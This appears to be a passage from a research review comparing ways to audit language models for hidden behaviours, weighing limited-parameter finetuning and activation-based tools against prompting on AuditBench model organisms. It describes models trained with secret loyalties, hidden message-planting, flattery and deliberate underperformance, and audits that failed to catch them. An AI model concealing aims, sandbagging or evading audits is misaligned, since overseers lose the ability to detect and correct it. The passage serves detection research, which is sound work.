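Another way to test for a suspected behaviour is to train the model slightly towards it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by training 3% to 25% of a model's parameters. Models that already have the behaviour respond more strongly than models that don't. This difference separated seven AuditBench models from plain Qwen3-14B, and also distinguished model organisms from controls that differed only in the hidden behaviour. Training too many parameters removes the difference.

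### Does looking inside add anything?

AuditBench gives some support to the view that looking inside a model adds little to good questioning. The same agent investigated the same models with every tool, and varied prompting beat all the tools that used activations. Activations helped most on AI regulation, but two prompting tools did slightly better even there. The comparison of language-model and autoencoder methods also supports this view. Prompting also produces examples of the behaviour, which are easier to interpret than features or scores.

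One reply is that the test models reveal their secrets too easily when questioned. If a model describes its secret as soon as it writes plain text, prompting will look more effective than it would against a model that hides its aim well. Amram cites Lamerton and Roger (2026), in which audits without internal access largely failed on a model with a narrow secret loyalty. Kocher and colleagues mention a 2025 contest on deliberate underperformance, in which the auditing team correctly classified only one of five models. An activation-based method might add more in cases like these.

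But narrow training leaves a constant trace in the activations, which should, if anything, make internal methods look better on AuditBench than they really are. The activation tools also gave no advantage on the hardest AuditBench models, where questioning did badly and the tools had the most room to help. This counts against the reply, though only for tools that examine one model. Google DeepMind's results with subtle behaviours suggest that comparing against a second model can matter a great deal.

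On balance, the evidence favours good questioning over the activation tools tested so far, but it does not settle whether comparing trait profiles helps. To test this directly, researchers could give the AuditBench agent a tool that reports the profile difference between each suspect model and a PRISM-4 model trained without a hidden behaviour. The agent would also investigate some of the models without hidden behaviours, to measure false alarms, and a second agent would use the same amount of computing time on scaffolded prompts.

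Flattery would be a poor test for choosing between internal comparison and questioning, because a sycophancy score should detect it and ordinary chat already does. The conversation-trained KTO models with a secret loyalty or a habit of planting messages would be more informative. If profile differences helped the agent find these behaviours and extra prompting did not, that would show internal comparison is useful. The case for relying on questioning would be much stronger if profile differences added nothing even with a relevant trait on the list, and the same happened with models trained on broad, varied data.
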